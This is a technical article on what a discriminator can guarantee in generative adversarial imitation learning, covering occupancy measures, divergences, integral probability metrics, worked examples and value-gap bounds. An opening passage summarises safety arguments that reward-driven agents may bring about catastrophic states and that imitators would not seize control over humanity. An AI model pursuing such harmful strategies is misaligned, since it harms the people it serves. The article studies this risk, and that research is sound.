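# What a Discriminator Can and Cannot Guarantee in Generative Adversarial Imitation

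## How adversarial imitation works and what it means to be close to the demonstrator

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of someone or something that already acts well. The one recorded is called the demonstrator, and the program is called the imitator. The demonstrator may be a person, such as a driver or a doctor choosing treatments, or it may be an algorithm. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that copies a factory-scheduling rule and then applies it to much larger problems. Engineers use imitation mostly when good behaviour is easier to show than to define as a numerical goal.

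The oldest method, behavioural cloning, trains the imitator on the recordings to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. Small errors carry the imitator into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proved that in the worst case the resulting loss grows with the square of the length of the task.

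Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, came out in 2016 as an answer to this problem. It adds a second network, the discriminator, which scores pieces of behaviour by whether they seem to come from the demonstrator or the imitator. The imitator then trains on those scores until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. How far this shows that the imitator behaves like the demonstrator depends on which differences the discriminator can detect.

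Some AI safety researchers are particularly interested in the answer because they see imitating humans as safer than pursuing a reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can bring about very bad states of the world if its reward departs, even rarely, from what its designers want. An imitator should have no reason to use a harmful strategy that its demonstrator would never choose. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a related theorem for a learner that has no discriminator and hands control back to the demonstrator when its models of the demonstrator disagree. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025) applied the idea to human extinction in *Imitation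 Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a human. The proposal is disputed. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano doubts that a system can match human behaviour exactly, and if it can't, the outcome depends on how it falls short.

### States, policies and occupancy measures

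At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Such a policy is memoryless because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and running a policy in the environment produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

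Many papers give later steps less weight by multiplying step t's contribution by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as an effective length of the task. With γ = 0.99, this length is 100 steps.

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, averaged over time steps. With discounting it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

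and for an episode of fixed length without discounting it is the plain average over the steps. One can picture it as stopping an episode at a random moment and writing down the state and the action. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. Some papers leave it out.

Two facts make this object useful. The expected total cost of a policy is a weighted sum over its occupancy measure,

expected total cost = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a),

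so two policies with equal occupancy measures incur equal expected costs under every cost function c that depends on the current state and action. Moreover, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, which one recovers by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s. A memoryless imitator that matches a memoryless demonstrator's occupancy measure has therefore matched its policy, at least in every state that the two ever reach.

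### The training loop

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a policy network and a discriminator network, both starting from random weights. It uses a fixed set of demonstrated trajectories and does not query the demonstrator during training. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits. Such runs are known as rollouts. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid learning to walk, each round used 50,000 pairs and training took 1,500 rounds.
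2. Train the discriminator. Its output D(s, a), between 0 and 1, is an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the imitator. One gradient step changes its weights so as to raise the average of log D over the imitator's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrator's.
3. Turn the score into a reward of −log D(s, a). A pair that looks typical of the imitator has D near 1 and earns almost nothing, while a pair that looks typical of the demonstrator has D near 0 and earns a lot.
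4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with this reward standing in for one from the environment. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy's action probabilities. Then the next round begins with new rollouts.

Many later papers swap the labels, so that D is high for the demonstrator and the same reward is written as −log(1 − D). The reward changes during training because the discriminator always compares the demonstrator with the latest version of the imitator.

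Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators they had trained by reinforcement learning. On the humanoid task, with 80 demonstrated trajectories of about 50 steps each, behavioural cloning scored 1,397 and GAIL 10,201, against 9,575 for the demonstrator. On Reacher, a task with a simple two-jointed arm, GAIL scored −67 with four trajectories, below both cloning (−11) and a random policy (−43). Each score is a total under the task's own cost function, so two quite different ways of walking could get the same score.

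Researchers still use GAIL and still find it hard to train. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game in which a player's peg strikes a ball, reports a GAIL run in which the discriminator classified only 55 to 60% of examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but the imitator played poorly. The discriminator had learned that the demonstrator stays close to the ball, but the policy update did not use this signal. The training recipe also froze the discriminator under some conditions, so its near-chance accuracy may be due as much to the freezing as to improvement in the imitator. *KlaskTron-IL* does not treat the failure as a fundamental limit of GAIL, and one configuration could hardly establish that. The run does show that discriminator accuracy during training is weak evidence of good imitation.

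### What an ideal discriminator measures

The theoretical case for GAIL comes from an idealised game in which the discriminator can be any function and always reaches its optimum. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) analysed this game for image generators in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and their argument also applies to imitation when occupancy measures replace image distributions.

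Write p for the demonstrator's occupancy measure and q for the imitator's. The discriminator maximises

V(D) = Σ [ q(s, a) · log D(s, a) + p(s, a) · log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

Because D is unrestricted, its value at one pair places no constraint on its value at another, and each term of the sum has its own maximum. The derivative of a single term with respect to D is q/D − p/(1 − D). It is zero at

D⋆(s, a) = q(s, a) / (p(s, a) + q(s, a)),

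and this is a maximum because both logarithms are concave. If the imitator visits a pair twice as often as the demonstrator, the best score is 2/3. If they visit it equally often, the best score is 1/2.

The next step is to put D⋆ back into V. This calls for the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q), the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities taken under the first. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two occupancy measures. Then D⋆ = q/(2m) and 1 − D⋆ = p/(2m). Each of the two sums gives up one log 2, which leaves

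V(D⋆) = −log 4 + KL(q ‖ m) + KL(p ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p, q).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two KL terms. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and is zero only when p and q are equal. Ho and Ermon omit the averaging, so their JS is twice as large. The imitator minimises V(D⋆), and therefore the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. V(D⋆) reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when the two measures match exactly. Ho and Ermon's full objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, but they set its weight to zero on every task except Reacher.

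By the same formula, the reward at the optimum, −log D⋆, equals log(1 + p/q). It is large where the imitator goes too rarely and close to zero where it goes too often, but it is never negative, so it does not penalise excess visits. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compare it with log(p/q), the reward in the related method AIRL, which does penalise them. The choice of reward affects how stable training is, and a reward function they found by automated search did better than both on tasks outside the search.

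Practice departs from the ideal game in several ways. The convergence proof in Goodfellow and colleagues requires the discriminator to reach its optimum in every round, whereas GAIL takes one gradient step per round. Training also uses only a sample from the true p. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, exactly matching the recorded frequencies would bar the imitator from every pair missing from the recordings. Finally, a real discriminator is a network of limited size, so, as Xu and colleagues note, it measures a different and more limited distance than the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

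### Total variation, KL and Wasserstein distance

There are several standard ways to say how far apart two distributions P and Q are, and they support different promises.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. When outcomes are discrete, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x.

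The KL divergence is not symmetric, and it has no upper limit. If P gives some outcome a positive probability and Q gives it none, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, even if the outcome is rare under P.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) introduces it as the least average distance that sand must travel to turn one pile into another. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among all functions with slope at most 1.

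*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses a small example to show how KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance differ. P is spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and Q along a parallel segment a distance θ to the right. The Wasserstein distance is θ, which can be arbitrarily small, but for any nonzero θ, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite because the segments share no points. On a bounded space, if KL divergence shrinks to zero, so does total variation, and if total variation shrinks to zero, so does the Wasserstein distance, but neither converse holds.

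Total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions over whole trajectories is an attractive measure for safety. If it is at most ε, then an event with probability r under the demonstrator has probability at most r + ε under the imitator. This holds for every event that a complete record of the episode would reveal, including harms that nobody thought to list beforehand. A small Wasserstein distance does not limit the probability of harm in this way. For example, shifting a car's path by two centimetres adds little Wasserstein distance, but the car may now scrape the kerb on every trip. The total variation bound is weak for rare events because ε is added however small r is. If the demonstrator causes some accident once in a million episodes and ε is 0.005, the imitator could still cause it about 5,000 times as often.

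### The fault-light example

An invented example illustrates these quantities. A machine operator works shifts of 100 steps. In 1 shift in 200, a fault light comes on for a single step. The demonstrator pauses the machine for that step, while the imitator keeps it running. They behave identically whenever the light is off, and pausing has no effect on later steps.

The fault light stays off in 199 of every 200 shifts, and in those shifts the two distributions over trajectories agree. In the remaining shift the trajectories always differ, because one includes a pause while the light is on and the other does not. The total variation distance between the distributions over whole shifts is therefore 1/200, or 0.005.

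The occupancy measure averages the same difference over all the steps. The light is on in 1 step out of 20,000, a frequency of 0.00005. The table gives the undiscounted occupancy measures and the ideal discriminator's scores, with all the pairs in which the light is off grouped together.

| State and action | Demonstrator, p | Imitator, q | Ideal score, D⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light off, any action | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1/2 |
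| Light on, pause | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |
| Light on, carry on | 0 | 0.00005 | 1 |

The total variation distance between the occupancy measures is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.00005. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.00005 · log 2, or about 0.000035, so the value of the ideal game is −1.38623, compared with −1.38629 for a perfect imitator. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions. KL(p ‖ q) becomes finite and small if the imitator sometimes pauses. For example, if it pauses at 1 in 100 lit fault lights, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.00005 · log 100, or about 0.00023. KL(q ‖ p) stays infinite if the imitator ever carries on under a lit fault light, because the demonstrator never does. The Wasserstein distance depends on how the designer encodes the actions. It is 0.00005 if "pause" and "carry on" are one unit apart, and 0.0005 if they are ten units apart.

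The plant's owner cares whether the machine runs while the fault light is on. The probability of this in a shift is 0 for the demonstrator and 0.005 for the imitator, which is the largest difference the total variation bound on whole shifts allows. Getting the same figure from the occupancy measures requires multiplying by the 100 steps in a shift. Over 10,000 shifts, the light comes on about 50 times, and the imitator keeps the machine running every time.

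## The distance that a limited discriminator measures

Training can change a real discriminator's weights but not its architecture. The set F of all functions the network can compute for some choice of weights is its discriminator class, and the distance the discriminator measures depends on F.

### Integral probability metrics

Let f be a function that gives every state-action pair a score. The integral probability metric, or IPM, for the class F is the largest difference in average score that any function in F produces between the demonstrator's occupancy measure p and the imitator's occupancy measure q:

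d_F(p, q) = sup over f in F of | Σ p(s, a) · f(s, a) − Σ q(s, a) · f(s, a) |.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of these differences exceeds. It replaces a maximum because the functions in F may bring the difference ever closer to a value that none of them reaches.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu et al., 2009) shows that several standard distances differ only in the choice of F.

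- **Total variation.** F contains every function with values between 0 and 1. The best one scores 1 wherever p is larger than q and 0 elsewhere, so the difference in averages is a difference in the probability of one event. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let scores run from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.
- **Wasserstein distance.** F contains every function with slope at most 1.
- **Kolmogorov distance.** F contains only threshold rules on a number, such as "score 1 if the speed is at most t".
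- **Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.** This distance starts from a kernel, a formula k(x, y) for how similar two inputs are. F contains weighted sums of similarities to chosen points, with a limit on their overall size. One can solve for the best function directly. The squared distance is the average similarity of two independent draws from p, plus the same average for q, minus twice the average similarity between a draw from p and a draw from q.

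Neural-net distance is the IPM whose class is a set of neural networks with a bounded number of weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) introduced the name in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* because adversarial training works with this distance when its stated aim is a Wasserstein distance. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) likewise treats the network as a substitute for the ideal class, provided the network's class is rich enough to approximate it.

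No choice of F turns an IPM into the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon and KL are φ-divergences, which average some function of the ratio p/q. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an IPM and a φ-divergence.

### Larger classes and distances of zero

Adding functions to F never lowers the distance, since the supremum still covers all the old functions. A designer can therefore get a smaller distance for the same imitator by using a weaker discriminator, and distances measured with two different discriminator networks are not directly comparable.

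A mathematical metric is zero only between identical things. An IPM is always symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero between two different distributions, which makes it a pseudometric. For example, if F contains only constant functions, every distance is zero.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, showed when a distance of zero implies that two distributions are equal. If two distributions give the same average to every function in F, they do the same for every weighted sum of those functions. A distance of zero therefore implies equality if such sums, plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, this condition is also necessary. Even networks with a single neuron meet it if their weights are unrestricted.

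That theorem covers only a distance of exactly zero, which training on real data hardly ever reaches. Zhang and colleagues note that the ratio of a standard distance to the neural-net distance can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also assumes that the discriminator reads the whole input. If a designer leaves out part of the record, adding neurons will not make up for the omission.

### A three-bit example

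Suppose a machine has two independent sensors, each equally likely to read high or low. The demonstrator stops the machine exactly when the readings disagree. The imitator ignores the sensors and decides whether to stop the machine by flipping a fair coin, so it makes the wrong choice half the time.

In each case, bits x₁ and x₂ record the sensor readings (1 for high), and x₃ records the action (1 for stop). The demonstrator's x₃ is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so the demonstrator produces 000, 011, 101 and 110 with probability 1/4 each. The imitator's bits are independent, and it produces each of the eight combinations with probability 1/8. The two probabilities differ by 1/8 on every combination, so the total variation distance is half of 8 · 1/8, or 1/2.

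A discriminator that reads only the first sensor and the action cannot distinguish the demonstrator from the imitator. Under the demonstrator, the second sensor reverses the action that goes with a given first reading half the time, so the pair (x₁, x₃) takes each of its four values with probability 1/4, as it does under the imitator. The same holds for the other two pairs. Every function of one or two bits therefore has the same average under both, and the distance for this class is 0. Adding up the scores of many such discriminators does not help, because the total also has the same average under both.

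A discriminator that reads all three bits can do better. One neuron can check whether at least two of the bits are 1, which happens with probability 3/4 for the demonstrator and 1/2 for the imitator, a difference of 1/4. No single neuron with scores between 0 and 1 can achieve a larger difference. Three neurons can check whether at least one, at least two and all three bits are 1. A second layer can then combine their outputs into a score of 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. The demonstrator's average score is then 1 and the imitator's is 1/2, and the difference of 1/2 equals the total variation distance.

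A worse imitator might stop the machine exactly when the sensors agree, which is always the wrong choice. Each pair of its bits also takes all four values equally often.

| Discriminator class | Distance, coin-flip imitator | Distance, always-wrong imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of one or two bits, and weighted sums of them | 0 | 0 |
| One neuron that reads all three bits | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three neurons and a second layer | 1/2 | 1 |
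| All functions with scores from 0 to 1 (total variation) | 1/2 | 1 |

Kernel distances follow the same pattern. The polynomial kernel (1 + x · y)², whose functions combine at most two bits at a time, gives an MMD of 0 for both imitators. With an exponent of 3, the functions include the product of all three bits, and the MMD is positive.

The construction works for any number of bits. *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (2026) describes two distributions over n bits that agree on every set of n − 1 bits, although the parity of the whole string (whether its number of ones is even or odd) separates them perfectly. Cryptographers use such pairs to share a secret among n people so that no group of n − 1 can learn anything about it.

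Exact cancellation of this kind is unusual outside cryptography. If each sensor reads high 45% of the time and the imitator matches the demonstrator's overall rate of stopping, the best two-bit discriminator measures a distance of about 0.05, while the total variation distance is still about 0.50.

### Log loss and average scores

GAIL's discriminator maximises a sum of logarithms, and an IPM compares plain averages. Arora and colleagues put both into one formula with a "measuring function" φ. With D high for the imitator, as before, it reads

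sup over D in F of [ Σ q · φ(D) + Σ p · φ(1 − D) ] − 2φ(1/2).

Setting φ(t) = t gives the IPM, provided F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D. Setting φ(t) = log t gives the log-loss version that GAIL uses. When F contains every function with scores from 0 to 1, the IPM equals total variation and the log-loss version equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a discriminator gives every example a score of either 0.01 or 0.99 and is right 60% of the time on both demonstrator and imitator. Its average scores for the two differ by 0.196, so it has detected a real difference. But its average log loss is 1.85, much worse than the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) it would get by scoring every example 0.5.

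The two versions are nevertheless related. Write a for the imitator's average score and b for the demonstrator's. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log D is at most the logarithm of the average of D. This gives

Σ q · log D + Σ p · log(1 − D) ≤ log a + log(1 − b) ≤ 2 · log( (1 + a − b)/2 ).

The last step holds because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The average loss L is minus half of the left-hand side, and rearranging gives

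a − b ≥ 2e^(−L) − 1.

A loss below 0.693 therefore guarantees some gap in average scores, and if F contains the constant 1/2, the log-loss version is zero whenever the IPM is zero.

In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues proved that if a log-type distance is at its minimum for a class of networks, the networks' raw outputs have equal averages under both distributions. A raw output is the number a network computes before the final step converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If a network's raw outputs had different averages, scaling them down towards zero would give scores very close to 1/2 that still lean the right way. These scores would do slightly better than answering 1/2 every time, so the distance would not be at its minimum. The argument needs a network class that allows such scaling, and nearly all do.

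### The trained discriminator, the best in its class and total variation

A training run produces one discriminator D, which need not be the best in its class. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, three quantities stand in a fixed order:

score gap of the trained D ≤ d_F(p, q) ≤ TV(p, q).

The left inequality holds because D is one of the functions in F, and the right one because F is part of the class of all functions with scores between 0 and 1. In the coin-flip example, suppose training leaves a single neuron with the rule "all three bits are 1". The imitator produces three 1s with probability 1/8 and the demonstrator never does, so the trained gap is 1/8. The best single neuron achieves a gap of 1/4, and total variation is 1/2.

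Further training can bring D closer to the best function in F, but it cannot raise d_F itself. Raising it requires a larger network or additional inputs. In GAIL, the policy also keeps changing while D trains.

An experiment in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) suggests how quickly a discriminator can improve once the policy stops changing. In it, a simulated humanoid learned to walk with Adversarial Motion Priors, a relative of GAIL whose discriminator classifies pairs of successive states. The experimenters froze the policy after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against it. Each time, the discriminator classified every example correctly within 75 iterations.

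This result is limited evidence because all three policies were at an early stage of training (a full run on that task used 60 million samples) and the paper does not mention testing on held-out examples, so memorisation may account for part of the result. Perfect classification also does not prove that the walking was bad, because a discriminator can perfectly separate two distributions that differ only by a tiny shift, like the parallel line segments in *Wasserstein GAN*.

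### Reading a loss near 0.693 or an accuracy near 50%

A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input has an average loss of 0.693. The ideal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed does this only when the two distributions are equal. A real discriminator may also do it because its function class is too weak, as with the two-bit discriminators in the sensor example, or because training has not found a good function in the class.

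The loss and the accuracy can also disagree. A discriminator that gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99 in 90% of cases and about 0.001 in the rest is 90% accurate, but its average loss is about 0.693. If every demonstrator example scores 0.51 and every imitator example scores 0.99, the usual cut-off at 1/2 labels everything as the imitator's, so accuracy is 50%, although a cut-off at 0.75 would make no errors.

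An accuracy of 50% amounts to guessing only if the two sources supply the same number of examples. With nine imitator samples for every demonstrator sample, a discriminator that always answered "imitator" would be right 90% of the time. The documentation of `imitation`, an open-source library that includes GAIL, specifies one imitator sample for every demonstrator sample in each discriminator batch.

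With equal numbers of expert and learner examples, a discriminator with accuracy A labels examples as expert at rates that differ by 2A − 1 between the two distributions, so their total variation distance is at least 2A − 1. For example, an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2. These lower bounds assume that the examples represent the full distributions, and a fresh classifier tested on held-out data gives more reliable ones. Neither loss nor accuracy gives an upper bound. At 50% accuracy, the total variation distance could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

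### The KlaskTron-IL run

These quantities may have been very far apart in the GAIL run in *KlaskTron-IL*, the table-game benchmark. Over about 5 million training steps, the discriminator had the accuracy of 55 to 60% mentioned earlier and a loss of about 0.68. By the formulas above, the loss guarantees a score gap of only 0.013, and the accuracy guarantees a total variation distance of 0.1 to 0.2. Both figures are rough because training gave extra weight to steps in which someone scored.

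The finished player drifted to the centre of the board and stayed passive. In games against itself, it committed the fault of ending with a peg in a goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning. It also commanded a velocity of exactly ±1.0 m/s, the limit set for its training, on 99.65% of steps. The benchmark's expert, a program trained by reinforcement learning, never exceeded ±0.2 m/s.

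Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, who built the benchmark, tested what the discriminator had learned by varying the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert play and keeping everything else fixed. The score always fell as the distance grew, but only from 0.52 to 0.50, which lowers the reward from about 0.74 to 0.69 in the usual GAIL formula. They warn that this weak response to the ball may not explain the poor play, because the expert's and imitator's commands differed so much in size that the discriminator may have separated them on size alone.

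How a discriminator could have used command size depends on which demonstrations GAIL learned from. If they came from the ±0.2 m/s expert, the rule "some velocity component exceeds 0.5 m/s in either direction" would pick out at least 99.65% of the finished imitator's steps and none of the demonstrator's. Total variation would be at least 0.9965, and the rule would be about 99.8% accurate. A very small network can express this rule, so the shortfall would lie in training rather than in the discriminator class. Training froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on imitator samples exceeded 75%, which may have directly caused the shortfall.

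*KlaskTron-IL* does not state which demonstrations GAIL used, however. Its comparison of ±0.2 with ±1.0 m/s suggests the expert's, but the dataset also includes 27 minutes of human play. The researchers reconstructed the actions in those recordings from changes in the peg's position, and they give no upper limit for the resulting speeds. A human player could well have moved faster than the expert, because the game does not impose the ±0.2 m/s limit. Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, the paper on the robot platform, allow commands of up to ±0.4 m/s and report a peak peg speed of 0.5 m/s. A threshold closer to 1.0 m/s might still separate human play from the imitator's, but confirming that would require the recorded speeds and the discriminator's accuracy on the finished policy. The reported 55 to 60% may describe an earlier stage of training, before the imitator's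 commands reached the limit.

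## What is guaranteed for costs the discriminators can express

A small distance d_F(p, q) limits the difference between p and q in the average score of every function in F. Designers usually care about a cost that nobody gave to the discriminator, such as fuel use or injuries. An inequality extends the limit to every cost built by scaling and adding functions in F.

### The span inequality

Let g be a function of state and action, and suppose that

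g = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ,

where every fᵢ belongs to F and the weights may be negative. The span of F is the set of all such functions. Write E_p[g] for the average of g under the demonstrator's occupancy measure and E_q[g] for its average under the imitator's. The constant w₀ adds the same amount to both averages and cancels, which leaves

|E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ Σ |wᵢ| · |E_p[fᵢ] − E_q[fᵢ]| ≤ (Σ |wᵢ|) · d_F(p, q).

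The second step holds because no function in F has averages that differ by more than d_F. There are usually many ways to write g as a weighted sum, and the one with the least total weight gives the best bound. The variation norm of g, or ‖g‖_F, is this least total weight (strictly, an infimum). Hence

|E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ ‖g‖_F · d_F(p, q).

Zhang and colleagues state this result for classes that contain −f whenever they contain f. The inequality holds without this condition if there is an absolute value inside the supremum.

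The machine with two sensors makes a good test. Let F be the single neurons that read all three bits, and let g be 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 when it is odd. No single neuron computes g, but a weighted sum of four neurons does. Each of the four compares the input with one of the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110, and scores 1 if at least two of the three bits agree. An input with an even number of ones passes exactly one of these comparisons, and an input with an odd number passes three. Therefore

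g = 3/2 − ½(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄),

with a total weight of 2. The best single neuron measures a distance of 1/4 for the coin-flip imitator, so the averages of g can differ by at most 2 · 1/4 = 1/2. They do differ by 1/2, which also proves that no other decomposition has a total weight below 2.

Adding functions to F never raises the norm of a given cost and never lowers the distance. If the designer adds the two-layer network that computes g, the norm falls to 1, the distance rises to 1/2 and the bound does not change. Multiplying every score by 10 also leaves the bound unchanged, because the distance becomes ten times larger and every norm ten times smaller. One therefore needs to know a cost's norm to judge what a distance of 0.01 guarantees for that cost.

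### Costs that F can only approximate

Suppose g lies outside the span. For each number r, let f_r be a function in the span with norm at most r, and let ε(r) be the largest error it makes as an approximation of g at any input. Replacing g by f_r changes each of the two averages by at most ε(r), and the span inequality takes care of f_r. The resulting bound holds for every r, so one may choose the best:

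|E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ inf over r of [ 2ε(r) + r · d_F(p, q) ].

Increasing r makes the approximation closer but multiplies the distance by a larger factor. If ε(r) = 1/r and the distance is 0.01, the bound is smallest at r ≈ 14, where it is about 0.28. If the distance is 0.0001, the smallest bound is about 0.028, so making the distance 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller. In general, if the approximation error falls like 1/r^κ, the smallest bound shrinks like the distance raised to the power κ/(κ + 1).

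Weighted sums of single neurons can approximate any continuous cost on a closed and bounded set of inputs, so ε(r) goes to zero, and the bound for every such cost goes to zero as the distance does. But it can shrink very slowly. Zhang and colleagues derived the rate for rectified neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs or zero, whichever is larger. For costs whose size and slope are at most 1, the bound shrinks like the distance to the power 2/(n + 3), where n is the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot common in imitation experiments, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, so the exponent is 1/13, and halving the bound requires a distance about 8,000 times smaller. This rate is a worst case, since a cost that happens to be the sum of a few neurons has a small norm however many inputs there are.

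Sharp events are harder still. Let g be 1 if a car is touching the kerb and 0 otherwise. Any continuous function that approximates g must pass from 1 to 0 near the point of contact, so somewhere its error is at least 1/2. The term 2ε(r) is then at least 1 for every r, which makes the bound uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning used this reasoning before discriminator networks were introduced. Engineers list features of a situation, such as a car's speed and its distance to the next car, and assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of them. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

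*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) describes two such methods as versions of one game, in which one player picks the reward that most favours the demonstrator and the other picks the policy. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method allows any weight vector of length at most 1. Syed and Schapire's 2007 multiplicative-weights method uses non-negative weights that add up to 1.

How the weights are constrained affects how much data the methods need. For an accuracy of ε, the number of demonstrations grows like k · log k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) for Abbeel and Ng and like log k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) for Syed and Schapire. The extra factor of k comes from the variation norm. If F consists of the k features, Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights, which add up to 1, give a norm of at most 1, but Abbeel and Ng's weight vector of length 1 can give a norm of √k. With a norm √k times larger, the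 same accuracy requires a distance √k times smaller, which takes k times as much data.

Syed and Schapire's guarantee also has a term of order ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest error in the best fit of the features to the true reward. This term plays the same role as 2ε(r). With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step can lower the return by about 5 points, and more demonstrations do not reduce this loss.

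GAIL replaces the engineers' list of features with a network that learns its own. Its class F covers far more costs than a list of a few dozen features, but we can no longer tell directly which costs it covers.

### From distance to value gap

Since a policy's expected total reward is 1/(1 − γ) times its average reward, taking g to be the reward r in the span inequality gives

value gap ≤ ‖r‖_F / (1 − γ) · d_F(p, q).

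Xu and colleagues proved this in 2020 as a step toward their main theorem about GAIL. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.99, so the largest possible return is 100. If the reward has a norm of 3 and the distance is 0.01, the value gap is at most 3 · 100 · 0.01 = 3, so if the demonstrator earns 80, the imitator earns at least 77. If the norm is 200, the formula allows a gap of 200, which is more than the largest possible return. At this distance, the bound excludes nothing for any norm of 100 or more.

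The inequality applies to costs as well as rewards if they add up step by step. A cost that depends on the trajectory as a whole needs separate treatment.

This bound is linear in the effective length 1/(1 − γ), rather than quadratic as in the worst case for behavioural cloning, because an occupancy measure already includes the unfamiliar states that an imitator's errors lead to. Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using three demonstrated trajectories of 1,000 steps each. On HalfCheetah with γ = 0.9 (an effective length of 10 steps), cloning achieved a discounted return of 4.0, GAIL 1.9 and the demonstrator 10.6. With γ = 0.999 (1,000 steps), cloning achieved 537, GAIL 3,339 and the demonstrator 4,097. They add that the linear bound does not make GAIL better overall, and they found cloning competitive when demonstrations were plentiful.

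### The premises of the theorem

The distance in the value-gap bound is between the true occupancy measures, which nobody can observe. The main theorem in the 2020 paper replaces it with three errors. If the reward lies in the span of F, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

value gap ≤ ‖r‖_F / (1 − γ) · (policy-class error + estimation error + optimisation error).

**The reward must lie in the span of F.** Without this condition, the distance can be zero while the value gap is large, for example when F contains only constants. The condition is also hard to check, because engineers cannot compute the norm of a reward they have not written down. For a rich class, they may have good reason to think the norm is finite, but not that it is 3 rather than 200.

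The **policy-class error** is the smallest distance from the recordings that any policy available to the imitator can achieve. It is zero if the imitator can reproduce the recorded behaviour, but it may be positive if, for instance, the demonstrator reacts to an alarm and the imitator has no microphone. Xu and colleagues do not determine how large this error is for real policy networks.

Estimation error arises because training compares samples, and a rich discriminator class can find differences between them that are only accidents of sampling. The theorem measures this risk by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the functions in F can fit random ±1 labels on the sample. It adds a term of 12Δ · √(log(2/δ)/m) for m independent state-action pairs from each policy, where Δ is the largest absolute score. With Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 pairs, this term alone is 0.23, which allows a value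 gap of 69 points out of 100 in the example with a norm of 3. Reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 5.3 million pairs from each policy. GAIL came fairly close to the demonstrator on HalfCheetah with 3,000 recorded pairs, so the theorem is a better guide to how the error changes with the amount of data than to its size.

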